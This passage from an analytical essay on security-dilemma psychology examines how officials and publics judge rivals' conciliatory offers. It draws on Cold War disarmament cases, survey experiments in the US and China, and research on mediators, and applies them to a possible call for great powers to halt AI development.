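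Prior trust mattered more than Kydd had claimed. When players knew that only a third of partners were security seekers, pairs of security seekers failed to reach mutual restraint 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Rivals with a long history of hostility would presumably start with trust at least as low.

The experiment also gives some idea of why people held out. In situations where holding back in the first round was the better bet, security seekers armed 43 per cent of the time. In one of these, holding back was worth 91 cents on average and arming 65. After seeing a partner hold back, players who had armed raised their trust by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for players who had held back themselves. Those who had armed also guessed their partner's type correctly less often, 65 per cent of the time against 79. Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people habitually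 assume the worst. They acknowledge that fear of losing money may explain part of the arming. Players also stated their beliefs after making their first choice, so some may have been justifying it.

The players were students paired with other anonymous students whose types a computer had assigned, so hostility towards a nation or a leader cannot explain the shortfall. Reactive devaluation would presumably add to it. But the students had no advisers or diplomats and did not deal with a known partner over years, so experienced officials might come closer to the model, as Yoder and Haynes acknowledge.

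### The Soviet proposal of May 1955

In April 1953, six weeks after Stalin's death, President Eisenhower gave a speech in which he asked the Soviet government for several deeds that would impress him, including a treaty on Austria, which the wartime Allies still occupied.

The Soviet disarmament proposal of 10 May 1955 came close to terms that Western governments had written themselves. In June 1954 Britain and France had suggested that an international body oversee gradual cuts in armies and nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, accepted it as a basis for talks in September, and withdrew its acceptance the following February. In its May proposal it accepted almost all of the plan, including the Western figures for the size of armies and the principle of international inspection, and added a ban on nuclear tests. Five days later it signed a treaty that ended the occupation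 of Austria.

Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, uses American archives to reconstruct how officials read the proposal. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, told the National Security Council that the Soviet leaders were overextended and wanted relief from the cost of arms, but had not changed their ideology. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that only their tactics had changed and that a continued arms race was less risky than an agreement. Eisenhower was more open to the possibility that the Soviets had changed, but he worried about cheating. He reminded his advisers of Carthage, whose citizens gave up their arms because they believed Roman promises.

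Some of this suspicion was reasonable. Moscow had reversed its position twice in eight months, and a government gives up nothing by making an offer until somebody accepts it. Moscow also conceded in its proposal that inspectors might be unable to find hidden nuclear weapons. The Austrian treaty was better evidence of Soviet sincerity, because it required Soviet troops to leave land they held, and it was one of the deeds that Eisenhower had asked for. Yet in August Dulles and Eisenhower wrote that the Soviet moves did "measurably meet" the Western demand for deeds, but attributed them to the Soviet Union's need for relief, and so treated them as moves that an insincere government would also have made.

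Economic strain did not support the conclusion they drew. A state short of money has a reason to want a pause whether it seeks expansion or security. The strain may have been a reason to draw no conclusion about Soviet intentions from the offer, but it did not make the offer a sign of bad ones. Not everyone in the government accepted that the strain was so severe. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, wrote in July that the Soviet leaders could keep up an arms race without serious threat to their rule.

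At the Geneva summit that month, Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other's aircraft photograph its territory and would hand over information about its military bases. The Soviet leaders regarded this as licensed espionage and did not accept it, and most of the administration took their refusal as confirmation that the May offer had been a manoeuvre. But the proposal was a poor test of Soviet intentions, because a state that wanted only security and relied on secrecy to hide its weakness might have refused as readily as an expansionist one. American officials had won Radford's support for the plan by pointing out how much intelligence it would bring in, and Dulles expected the Soviet Union to refuse.

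### Dulles and the friendly acts he explained away

*Cognitive Dynamics and Images of the Enemy* (1967), by the political scientist Ole Holsti, examines how Secretary of State John Foster Dulles explained away conciliatory Soviet acts. The record of 1955 fits that account. Dulles had studied communist theory at length and inferred the Soviet leaders' aims from it. When they made an offer, he attributed it to hardship and Western pressure, and recommended more pressure. By that reasoning, a hostile act confirmed his view of them and a friendly one showed that his policy was working, so hardly anything they did could count against his view.

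Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival is a security seeker, and then sees three friendly acts, each twice as likely from a security seeker as from an expansionist. The odds rise from 1:4 to 8:4, or a probability of 67 per cent, the level at which a security seeker in the game above begins to hold back. An official who attributes each act to weakness stays at 20 per cent. The estimate should rise by less if one decision in Moscow lay behind all three acts, because they would not be separate pieces of evidence.

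Dulles may not have been the main obstacle, though. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, argues from declassified American documents that the two sides were close on the main terms of a treaty by May 1955, and that the United States did not want one. In game theory, this is Deadlock, a situation in which at least one side prefers mutual arming to mutual restraint. If the United States had that preference, it would have gone on arming even if it had been certain that the Soviet Union was sincere, and the step-by-step reciprocity that the psychologist Charles Osgood later recommended would not have stopped it.

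The minutes that Bowen quotes lend this some support. Dulles told the National Security Council in May that the Soviet leaders had gone a long way to meet the British and French without realising how far the United States differed from both. Eisenhower did not know what the differences were, and his disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, had to explain them. Radford also preferred an arms race in good part because he did not want to lose the American lead in nuclear weapons. Dulles was more flexible. His department favoured disarmament in stages with strict inspection, while Radford opposed negotiating at all.

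Holsti's account and Evangelista's can both be partly true. A government that doesn't want a treaty has a strong motive to judge its rival's offer insincere, and its officials have little reason to check. This makes it hard to measure misperception using the Cold War, because a refusal looks the same in the archives whether officials misjudged the offer or disliked the bargain.

Soviet documents have since confirmed some of the suspicions of 1955. Stalin's successors did want to move money from arms to consumer goods, and they also wanted a propaganda advantage. In July 1955 Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, told a closed meeting of the Central Committee that earlier Soviet proposals had given the West an excuse to refuse, and that the new one would remove that excuse. He also expected socialism to keep competing with capitalism and to win, and in 1956 he sent tanks into Hungary to keep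 it in the Soviet bloc.

The evidence counts against the suspicion that the Soviet Union had no intention of disarming. Khrushchev told the same meeting that they had to obtain arms cuts. By his own figures, which Western analysts generally accept, Soviet forces then shrank from about 5.8 million in 1955 to about 3.6 million in 1958, without any treaty. The cuts show that he was prepared to carry out the part of the offer about armies. They do not prove peaceful aims, because he believed that nuclear weapons had made large armies unnecessary, so he was giving up less than it seemed. American intelligence had also expected the Soviet Union to have some 700 heavy bombers able to reach the United States by 1959, a forecast that analysts soon found to be far too high. Radford's warning of a Soviet intercontinental missile by 1958 was more accurate, as the Soviet Union tested one in 1957.

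### Who pays if the offer fails

Washington did believe some later Soviet signals. Bowen compares nine attempts at reassurance and finds that American officials read five of them correctly.

| Soviet move | Washington's reading, according to Bowen |
|---|---|
| Disarmament proposal, 1955 | Wrong |
| Austrian State Treaty, 1955 | Wrong |
| Troop cuts, 1956 | Wrong |
| Troop cuts, 1960 | Right |
| First strategic arms agreements (SALT I), 1972 | Right |
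| Basic Principles Agreement, 1972 | Wrong |
| Helsinki accords, 1975 | Right |
| Second strategic arms treaty (SALT II), 1979 | Right |
| Troop cuts, 1988 | Right |

Bowen argues that officials consider whom a signal will hurt as well as how much. A dictator can pass an economic loss on to the population, so even a heavy loss is weak evidence of his own commitment. It is harder for him to avoid the anger of his generals, his security services or the hard-liners around him. If he makes an offer that they oppose, he puts his own position at risk, and foreign officials become more inclined to believe him. In this account, Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger trusted the SALT I offers because they thought the Soviet leaders were risking their standing to make them.

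This fits Kydd's game better than it may seem to, because generals have little reason to protest a cut they know is a sham. Genuine anger in the army is therefore evidence that the cut is real. To produce the same evidence, an expansionist leader would have to offend the people he needs for his next war, or persuade them to act offended and keep the secret.

Too much political risk makes an offer less credible, because a leader who may soon lose power can't guarantee that his successor will keep the promise. Evidence of opposition can also be ambiguous. In London in 1956, Khrushchev asked Stassen whether the United States would make a reduction if the Soviet Union cut a million men. Stassen doubted that the Soviet military would agree, and Khrushchev replied that his government would handle its generals. Bowen takes this as proof that Khrushchev was willing to face opposition at home. An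 American official could equally have concluded that Khrushchev controlled his generals and was risking nothing, and Washington did misjudge that year's troop cuts.

The evidence for the theory is only suggestive. All three of the moves made in 1955 and 1956 fooled Washington, but only one of the six later moves did, so growing experience or the Soviet Union's growing nuclear strength might explain the pattern just as well as political risk does. Bowen acknowledges that the 1955 proposal gives the theory only limited support and that officials' settled views of the Soviet Union explain that case better. Bowen also set out to study signals of reassurance, and counts a signal as successful when Washington believed it. These cases can show what persuades officials, but measuring how often political risk would mislead them would also require a set of insincere offers.

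### Gorbachev's offers, 1985 to 1988

When Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, he could not repair the stagnant economy while competing with the United States in an arms race. That August, in his first large gesture, he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration called the offer propaganda, pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, and continued its own. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times before giving it up in February 1987.

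The long Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing, during which the United States kept testing, was a real sacrifice, but not one suited to reassuring a rival, because an expansionist state would have lost much the same test data as a security seeker. The Soviet armed forces could also have reversed it within a few weeks. American officials might reasonably have concluded that the moratorium showed a wish to be seen as peaceful, but they had little reason to conclude more.

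The January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons, which the street survey used, required the United States to give up the space-based missile defences that Reagan had proposed in 1983. Many American officials dismissed the plan as a trap or a show. Reagan, who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons himself, was more interested, and at Reykjavik that October he and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on it. They failed because Reagan would not confine his missile defence programme to the laboratory. By then they disagreed over terms, and Reagan could have refused even if he had trusted Gorbachev completely.

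The Soviet moves that followed were easier to believe. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped the demand about missile defence from the talks on intermediate-range missiles, and in December he and Reagan signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and for the first time it let American inspectors watch at its own bases. In 1988 it began to withdraw its army from Afghanistan. Reagan's opinion of Gorbachev changed in the same period, and Bowen dates the real turn to 1987, after the two had met several times. Since the meetings and the concessions came together, the record can't show which persuaded him. Reagan came to trust Gorbachev but never changed his view of communism.

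The largest unilateral act came on 7 December 1988, when Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million men within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Bowen notes that the reductions went beyond the most far-reaching Western proposals on conventional forces. The cuts came close to the signal that Kydd's model calls for, and Kydd uses Gorbachev's strategy to illustrate it. The Soviet advantage in tanks was what NATO most feared in a surprise attack, so an expansionist would have given up a great deal by making these cuts, while Gorbachev could not afford the forces and did not want to use them.

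Gorbachev also took the kind of political risk that Bowen describes. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, and much of the Politburo opposed unilateral cuts. Gorbachev won the Politburo's acceptance by outlining his strategy without giving the numbers. He and his aides had the failure of Khrushchev's reforms in mind as they prepared the speech.

Washington's reaction was divided, even though the signal was about as strong as a government could send without a treaty. Reagan, with six weeks left in office, already regarded Gorbachev as a partner. President-elect George H. W. Bush and Brent Scowcroft, his choice for national security adviser, were willing to believe that Gorbachev himself might be sincere. But they feared that hard-liners could remove him and that underlying Soviet aims remained aggressive, and they thought Reagan had let his liking for Gorbachev affect his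 judgement. The new administration began with a long policy review, and in May 1989 Bush was still expressing cautious hope. Events that autumn did more to settle the question of Soviet intentions, as Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe and the Soviet troops stationed there did not intervene.

Later evidence supports some Western doubts about Gorbachev's offers but not others. It does not support the suspicion that he was buying time for a renewed offensive. At a private Politburo meeting in February 1988, he argued for weighing the country's security against its living conditions, much as he did in public, and his forces left the territory from which they could have attacked. The skeptics were right that he wanted something in return. He hoped for Western economic and diplomatic help, but that is compatible with sincerity, as was Khrushchev's wish to save money.

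Scowcroft was right to worry about hard-liners. In August 1991 Gorbachev's defence minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, joined an attempt to overthrow him. It collapsed within three days, but under other leaders it might have succeeded, and Washington could not have learned from Gorbachev's signals what his successors would do.

Suspicions of cheating also had some basis. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that a large radar near Krasnoyarsk violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as the Reagan administration had long maintained. The Soviet Union also ran a secret biological weapons programme throughout these years, in breach of a convention it had signed in 1972, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. A government could therefore make honest and costly cuts in one field while it broke its word in another, so Americans would have been wrong to treat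 the tank withdrawals as proof of good faith about biological weapons, or the weapons programme as proof that the withdrawals were a trick.

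## Whether officials, committees and the American and Chinese publics show these effects

Archives record how officials answered Soviet offers such as the one in 1955, but not how they would have answered the same offer from someone else. Experimenters can change who a proposal is said to come from, but their early participants were mostly students, voters and passers-by who answered alone. To get closer to the people who would judge a rival's proposal, political scientists have since run the same experiments on both politicians and the public, put people into committees, and surveyed Americans and Chinese in parallel.

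### Officials and citizens

Although officials have more practice than voters at reading foreign governments, Joshua Kertzer concluded in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) that political scientists overstate how differently political elites and the public react. His meta-analysis covered 162 paired treatments, in which researchers made the same change to the same scenario for a sample of each group and compared the responses. He also compared the two groups' foreign policy opinions in 12 waves of surveys over 43 years. Many of the gaps came from differences in the groups' basic characteristics, not from the elites' expertise.

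A reasonable first estimate is therefore that the typical source gap of 10 to 25 points applies to officials as well. The estimate is rough because not all of the 162 treatments concerned adversaries' offers. Elites could also react more strongly than the public on some subjects and less strongly on others, even though the average difference is small.

In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) recruited members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. They tested two costly signals that a state can use to show it will stand firm, which were making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break and spending money it will not get back. Both signals made the state's resolve more believable to the politicians as well as to the public. How much a politician believed the signals was more closely related to their general outlook on foreign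 policy than to their military or political experience. Because the signals concerned resolve, politicians who believed them might still doubt an offer of restraint.

Officials may start from a different opinion than citizens, even if they react to news in much the same way. *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) reports a survey from December 2022 that included 255 American policymakers, 231 think tank researchers, 789 academics and 1,931 members of the public. Respondents rated from 0 to 6 how much China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of ports, railways and other projects abroad, threatened American interests. Policymakers rated the threat 0.82 to 1.07 points higher than the other three groups did.

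Party explains at most part of this. Republican policymakers gave ratings 1.05 points higher than Democratic ones. Even if every policymaker had been a Republican and the comparison group had been evenly split, with the same party gap, party would account for only about half a point. Expertise may also matter. Security experts at think tanks rated the threat about 0.5 points higher than their colleagues, while East Asia experts gave lower ratings than other respondents. Policymakers may also know things that the others do not, and Lin and Ralston accept that the policymakers could be right.

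Officials may not say what they think about a rival. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 members of the Washington foreign policy community and surveyed nearly 500 professionals about China. They found a wide range of opinions, but many participants complained of "groupthink" or "hawkflation", and roughly a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure. An adviser who privately thought a Chinese call for a halt was sincere would have a career reason to keep quiet, so the leader might hear a more suspicious view than most advisers held.

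Officials also misjudge the public they answer to. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby, Monten and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 citizens from 2004 to 2024. Elites thought the public was more inward-looking than it was, and in a paired experiment they underestimated how much an international organisation's position would sway it. A government might therefore reject a call for a halt because it expects anger at home and underestimates how much an international body's backing would reduce that anger.

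### Committees

*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) used three large group experiments to test whether committees judge a rival's offer more fairly than their members would alone. They might, because averaging several opinions cancels errors that differ from person to person. The experiments covered biases that other researchers had linked to aggressive choices, including reactive devaluation, intentionality bias (the readiness to see harm as deliberate) and the tendency to gamble when facing a loss.

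Groups were just as susceptible to these biases as individuals. Whether the members decided as equals or in a hierarchy made no significant difference. Diverse groups showed about as much bias as more uniform ones and were slightly more likely to disagree.

This follows from averaging when the members share a bias. Suppose that people rate a rival's proposal 15 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 20. One person will rate the proposal below its fair value about 77 per cent of the time. If five people average their ratings, the standard deviation falls to about 9 points but the average error is still 15, so the group will rate the proposal too low about 95 per cent of the time. The committee's errors are more consistent than the individual's, and its members may mistake that consistency for accuracy.

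The same reasoning may explain why hierarchy and diversity did not help. A leader at the top of a hierarchy receives advice from people who distrust the same rival. Diversity cancels out errors only if a group's members err in opposite directions. If hawks mark a rival's proposal down by 20 points and doves mark it down by 10, a committee split evenly between them will be 15 points too low, and adding more doves will reduce the error but not remove it. To remove it, the committee would need someone who overrated the rival's offers, and governments seldom appoint such people to their security councils.

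Outside the laboratory, the balance of hawks and doves appears to affect decisions. Jost, Kertzer, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, examined 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They used machine learning to estimate how hawkish each of 1,134 decision makers was. The more hawks dominated the debate, the more likely presidents were to choose a conflictual policy, even after accounting for the president's own leanings. Presidents choose their advisers and may call in hawks when they already expect trouble, so part of this link may reflect the situation rather than the advice. The finding is compatible with the group experiments, because those concern how much of the members' shared bias survives discussion, while the archival study concerns which way the members leaned to begin with.

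Groups may also be slower to change their minds. In *Diplomacy by Committee*, Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes (2025) had individuals and groups judge an adversary's resolve before and after receiving new information. The groups started with significantly higher estimates and updated them less. A small group's first impressions may therefore shape its beliefs more than any later signal, even a costly one.

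A group should sometimes update less than an individual because it already has more evidence. If five people each bring an independent and equally informative piece of evidence to a meeting, a sixth such piece should get one-sixth of the weight in the group's estimate, but half the weight in the estimate of someone who had only one piece before. But if all five have read the same briefing, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and the group should update as much as an individual would.

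If the result for resolve carries over to sincerity, a committee could underestimate how likely a rival's alarm is to be real. In the earlier example, the rival's call for a halt should have raised the recipient's estimate that the alarm was real from 20 to 43 per cent. A committee that gave the call half its proper weight on the log-odds scale would stop at about 30 per cent, even if no member disliked the rival. A proposer could reduce this error by making the call before the recipient's committee has met and settled on a view.

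### Power and short deadlines

Pomeroy argues in *The Damocles Delusion* that feeling powerful makes a state less able to wait and see when a rival does something ambiguous, even though a powerful state has more margin for error. In survey experiments in China and the United States, respondents imagined leading either a strong or a weak country whose neighbour was acquiring nuclear weapons. Those who led the stronger country saw the neighbour as more threatening.

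Pomeroy's explanation is that a sense of power makes people rely more on intuition and less on reflection. In the Chinese experiment, power amplified the effect of respondents' existing beliefs about the neighbour's aggressive intentions. In the American experiment, it increased respondents' aversion to loss and sense of urgency, which helped to explain why they saw a greater threat. Pomeroy also draws on a survey of Russian elites and on Cold War texts, so the argument does not depend only on people playing the role of leaders.

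If this is right, a government with a large lead in AI would not judge a rival's call to halt more calmly, even though a mistake would harm it less. We cannot tell from the experiment how long the effect lasts. A person who has just been told to imagine leading a great power may feel the change more strongly than a minister who has worked for one for twenty years.

Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue in *Shooting from the Hip* that people's first instinct is to stand firm and retaliate, in line with the deterrence model, and that careful thought tends to favour diplomacy. Their evidence comes from an experiment that put respondents under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, a large analysis of texts by American foreign policy elites in the Cold War, and a case study of President Reagan. A recipient with hours to answer a call for a halt would be closer to the hurried respondents than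 a treaty negotiator would, but would still have far more time to think than those respondents had. Haste makes suspicion more likely, but suspicion and a firm response may be sound against an expansionist.

### The American and Chinese publics

The spiral model depends on people on each side failing to see how their own side looks to the other. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, looked for this failure with parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. They found responses consistent with the security dilemma in both publics, especially among Chinese respondents. Survey respondents do not set military budgets, but in Richardson's equations a stronger reaction in one country raises arms levels in both, even if the other reacts no more strongly than before.

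The experiment also tested whether perspective taking, or considering the other side's point of view, makes people less hostile, as scholars of international relations have long hoped. It did change respondents' policy preferences, but often towards escalation instead of cooperation. In a second version of the paper's abstract, which Quek published, the three researchers add that perspective taking can backfire when people feel that their identity or goals are under threat.

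This can happen without any failure of empathy. In the game used above to explain costly signals, a security seeker should hold back only if the chance that the other side will also hold back is at least two-thirds. Suppose an American thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that China is a security seeker, and assumes that a security seeker would hold back, so she favours restraint. She then realises how frightening American weapons look from Beijing. She still puts the chance that China wants only safety at 80 per cent, but now thinks that only 70 per cent of security-seeking Chinese leaders would trust the United States enough to hold back. The chance of Chinese restraint falls to 56 per cent, below two-thirds, and arming becomes the better choice.

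Perspective taking can also strengthen an existing fear. Someone who already believes that the rival wants to expand will probably imagine an expansionist's plans when asked to think as the rival does, and find them alarming.

*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint on the South China Sea dispute, instead concludes from replication data that perspective taking reduced support for escalation. The data come from surveys and experiments in China and the United States. The preprint went online without review, so it deserves less weight than the published finding, but the disagreement is still a reason not to treat escalation as the usual result everywhere. A safer conclusion is that the effect can go either way, depending on what people already believe and fear.

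Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested four other prompts on the American and Chinese publics, in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. The prompts asked respondents to consider whether offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart, how much the two economies depend on each other, the existence of nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side may fear the other. None of the four easily reduced the perceptions of threat that drive the security dilemma. However, Jervis expected two states to be safer when their weapons really can be told apart, and reminding people of this idea doesn't make the actual weapons any less ambiguous. The result is evidence against trying to reassure the public with arguments, but it provides little evidence about the effect of changing the weapons.

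These findings concern how people see threats. The Chinese evidence is more direct on how people judge a concession to a rival, which is closer to reactive devaluation. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2018) described a crisis to Chinese respondents and varied how a leader made a concession. The leader could promise economic sanctions instead of force, appeal to China's peaceful identity, cite the cost of conflict to the country's development, or accept mediation by the United Nations. Each of these raised approval above the level for an unexplained concession. Backing down in the face of American military threats lowered approval below that level, especially among nationalists and hawks.

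The concession was the same in each version, so respondents were reacting to the pressure behind it. Some of this reaction is reasonable, since a government that yields to a threat may invite more threats. The result is a reason against wording a call to halt as "you must stop", particularly if the demand comes with a visible military warning. It also suggests that a Chinese leader who wanted to stop would find it easier to do so if the request came through the United Nations.

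A rival's satisfaction can also make a deal less acceptable to the Chinese public, as it did for Israeli doves who read that the Palestinians had accepted a concession. During the trade war between China and the United States, Quek and Koo (2024) studied how the Chinese government could describe backing down as a win. Some descriptions reduced public disapproval of backing down. But when the United States described its own conduct in the same way, it could undercut the Chinese government's effort, even if the United States was the one backing down. An American president who called a joint halt a victory might therefore make it harder for Beijing to keep to it.

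Neither public seems bound to think in purely zero-sum terms. In an experiment during the same trade war, Yeung and Quek (2022) found that people wanted to gain more than their trading partner when both sides gained. But that preference was offset when the partner was losing out, so people did not simply want to beat the rival. A Carnegie Endowment (2015) analysis of elite and public surveys from the two countries found that people who thought their own country exceptional did not necessarily disparage the other. This supports the earlier distinction between loyalty to one's own side and penalizing a proposal for its hostile author, because someone can show the first without the second.

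The Chinese government also has some influence over its public's reaction. In national survey experiments by Chan and Quek (2024), the persuasion techniques it uses to contain anti-foreign feeling made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, even when their feelings did not change. The techniques were less effective on highly patriotic citizens, unless those citizens could easily see that the government was trying to persuade them.

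### How Americans receive Chinese reassurance

The experiments on threat perception do not show the effect of offering reassurance. Powers and Strange (2023) tested this in *Can Rising Powers Reassure?* with staff at American foreign policy think tanks and members of the public. They described a hypothetical, undemocratic rising power and independently varied whether its foreign aid and investment followed or challenged prevailing international practice, and whether its leaders said they accepted the existing order.

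Conduct that supported the existing order generally reduced the sense of threat more than statements did, as Kydd's theory of costly signals predicts. When the rising power's conduct was already reassuring, a reassuring statement could reduce the sense of threat substantially further. The two samples responded similarly, consistent with Kertzer's meta-analysis. These results suggest that a government calling for a halt should stop its own systems first and then explain why, since an explanation without the stop would achieve less.

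The rising power was unnamed, so respondents brought no particular history to it. Lin and Ralston's survey named China. Every respondent read that the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called concerns about the Belt and Road Initiative in Africa overstated. The control group read nothing more, while each of the others also read one of three reasons. The changes below are relative to the control group, on the same 0-to-6 scale.

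| Reason Wang gave | Type of signal | Notable change in perceived threat |
|---|---|---|
| China is waiving and restructuring African countries' debts | Costly signal | Down 0.50 among think tank researchers |
| Africa will gain, and so will the United States if it takes part | Mutual gains | Down about 0.53 among Republican experts, security experts and experts on East Asia |
| The initiative resembles American investment, so criticism is a double standard | Fairness | Up about 0.23 among policymakers and the public |

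Policymakers were the group most worried about China, and none of the three signals appeared to reassure them. But the sample was too small to prove that officials are harder to reassure than others. The 255 policymakers were split into four groups of about 64. Assuming their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two groups would be uncertain by about half a point in either direction. The study could easily have missed a signal that calmed policymakers as much as the debt relief calmed think tank researchers.

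The same caution applies to the encouraging result among the 231 think tank researchers. They also formed four groups of about 58, so their 0.50-point fall was at the edge of what such a sample can detect. The study compared three signals with the control in each of four samples, which makes twelve comparisons. If no signal had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one comparison would still appear significant about 46 per cent of the time. The evidence that the public disliked the fairness argument is stronger, because almost 500 people read each version and the uncertainty was only about 0.2 points.

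Lin and Ralston attribute the fairness result to status. Someone who appeals to fairness treats the two countries as equals, and a recipient who does not see them that way may hear a demand for more than the other side is due. A Chinese call for a halt might therefore do worse if it pointed out that American companies take the same risks than if it mentioned only the shared danger. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the survey did not ask respondents whether they saw China as an equal, and they may simply have disliked being called hypocrites.

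All four versions also came from the Chinese foreign minister, so the survey measures the effect of a Chinese message's content but not of its source. Respondents had only Wang's word that China was giving up money. Anyone who doubted him would have seen the costly signal as empty words, which may partly explain why its effect was limited.

A proposer may overestimate how much its signal has achieved. In three laboratory experiments, Quek (2016) randomly made some participants more determined to prevail in a dispute and let them spend money to show it. The determined participants spent more, but the recipients did not give way as the senders had expected. These experiments also concerned resolve, but if senders overestimate the effect of reassurance in the same way, a government that had sacrificed a lot to show its good faith would be surprised by a cool reply and might take it as hostility.

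### What the experiments leave out

Critics often object that people who judge imaginary situations behave differently from people in real ones. To examine this objection, Kertzer and four colleagues repeated several survey experiments with different degrees of realism in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023). Telling respondents that a situation was hypothetical made no substantial difference. Adding context weakened the effect of whatever the researchers had varied, and the identity of the countries mattered in some situations. An official who reads a forty-page briefing may therefore respond less to any one feature of an offer, including who made it, than a respondent who reads a paragraph.

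The experiments that varied realism did not vary the stakes, so participants had nothing to lose, as in the early surveys. Participants also lacked the classified information that officials see. Intelligence could correct a public misreading, as when it allowed the Reagan administration to identify the Soviet radar that broke a treaty, or create one, as with the forecast of 700 Soviet bombers. An experimenter could give some participants a mock intelligence report, but could not reproduce the years an official spends learning which sources to trust.

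Most "elite" samples also contain few people who are still in office. The policymakers in Lin and Ralston's survey had worked in the administrations of George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Donald Trump in his first term, and they answered nearly two years after that term ended. Other researchers use think tank staff. Such people know the subject and may return to government, but they don't face an official's pressures when they answer. The Knesset experiment is a rare exception, but it involved legislators in Israel, which is not one of the two main AI powers.

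Evidence on Chinese officials is scarcer still. The Chinese participants in the experiments above were mostly ordinary citizens. The Carnegie Endowment's analysis included Chinese elites, but opinion surveys cannot show how those elites would react if the same offer came from a different author. Chinese respondents may also give answers they consider politically safe. If they are equally cautious whichever version they read, their caution will distort overall ratings more than the differences between randomly assigned groups. But caution could vary with the version. Respondents may feel less safe criticising a Chinese leader who has accepted mediation than one who has given in to American threats, and the resulting difference in their answers would look like a difference in opinion.

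## What has been shown to reduce the distortion

Researchers have rarely reached serving officials, so the evidence on remedies also comes mainly from students and voters. The remedies act on different causes. A remedy that reduces dislike of an enemy will not change a sound inference from the enemy's interests, nor should it. A proposer can also narrow the source gap by hiding facts that the recipient was right to consider, but trust gained this way only makes the recipient easier to cheat.

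### Changing the messenger

A proposer can hide its role in a plan by having a neutral party present it. Four in five Americans surveyed approved of the 1986 nuclear plan when they thought analysts had written it, but the interviewers did not tell them that the Soviet leader wanted it. Governments find it hard to keep that kind of secret from each other. The earlier model, in which a proposer offers only plans that benefit it, shows how much a messenger can help once the recipient knows who is behind the plan.

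Suppose the two sides' interests are partly opposed, with a correlation of −0.5, and Norway mediates. If Norway writes a plan without consulting the adversary, the recipient learns nothing about whom it suits and has no reason to value it less. If Norway only delivers the adversary's plan, the recipient should lower its valuation by 0.40 standard deviations, as it would if the adversary had sent the plan itself. The same discount applies if Norway writes the plan and the adversary publicly accepts it, because acceptance shows that the plan suits the adversary. Israeli doves seem to have reasoned similarly when they became less favourable to a concession that the Palestinians had accepted.

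Mediators can avoid part of the problem by putting their own plan to both sides, taking each answer in confidence, and announcing the result only if both say yes. The recipient's hard-liners then can't campaign against the plan on the ground that the enemy has welcomed it. The procedure can also spare both sides embarrassment and keep dislike of the adversary from spreading to the plan. But the recipient's yes counts only if the adversary has also said yes, so a careful recipient should still apply the reasonable discount of 0.40.

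The United Nations result in *Can China Back Down?* is only indirect evidence for neutral messengers, because respondents judged their own leader's conduct in an imaginary crisis with Japan, not a rival's plan delivered by the United Nations.

The better evidence concerns endorsement by figures on the recipient's own side. *Topology of a Gordian Knot* (Assouline and Trager, 2015) describes a survey in which interviewers approached 1,054 Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza about a settlement that would divide Jerusalem. Israel and a Palestinian state would share sovereignty over the Haram al-Sharif, the hilltop that Jews call the Temple Mount, and Jews would gain a right to pray there. Approval was 24 per cent when the description mentioned no religious authorities, and 36 per cent when it added that the current mufti, a senior Islamic jurist, and his predecessor were ready to accept the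 plan. In both cases, respondents knew that the plan came out of talks with Israel.

Improving the deal did less to raise approval than involving the muftis. Offering full Palestinian sovereignty over the site produced no detectable rise, which surprised the researchers. But the design assigned only a tenth of respondents to that version, about 38 of the 384 analysed, so the survey could easily have missed a gain of 15 points.

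Endorsers may also be punished for speaking up. In December 2014 a cleric, Yassin al-Ajlouni, argued publicly for a Jewish right to pray at the site. He soon withdrew the argument, and according to press reports the Jordanian authorities then arrested him.

### Letting the recipient choose

In 1962 Charles Osgood proposed that one side in the Cold War announce a series of small conciliatory steps and carry them out on schedule, whether or not the other side had responded. It would invite the rival to reciprocate, choose steps the rival could verify, and keep enough weapons to defend itself throughout. Announcing the steps shows the rival how to interpret them, and carrying out a series makes each step harder to dismiss as an accident or a stunt.

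President Kennedy did something similar on 10 June 1963, when he said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. But the treaty might have come without the gesture. Kennedy announced in the same speech that talks on a test ban would soon open in Moscow, and the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both him and Khrushchev eight months before.

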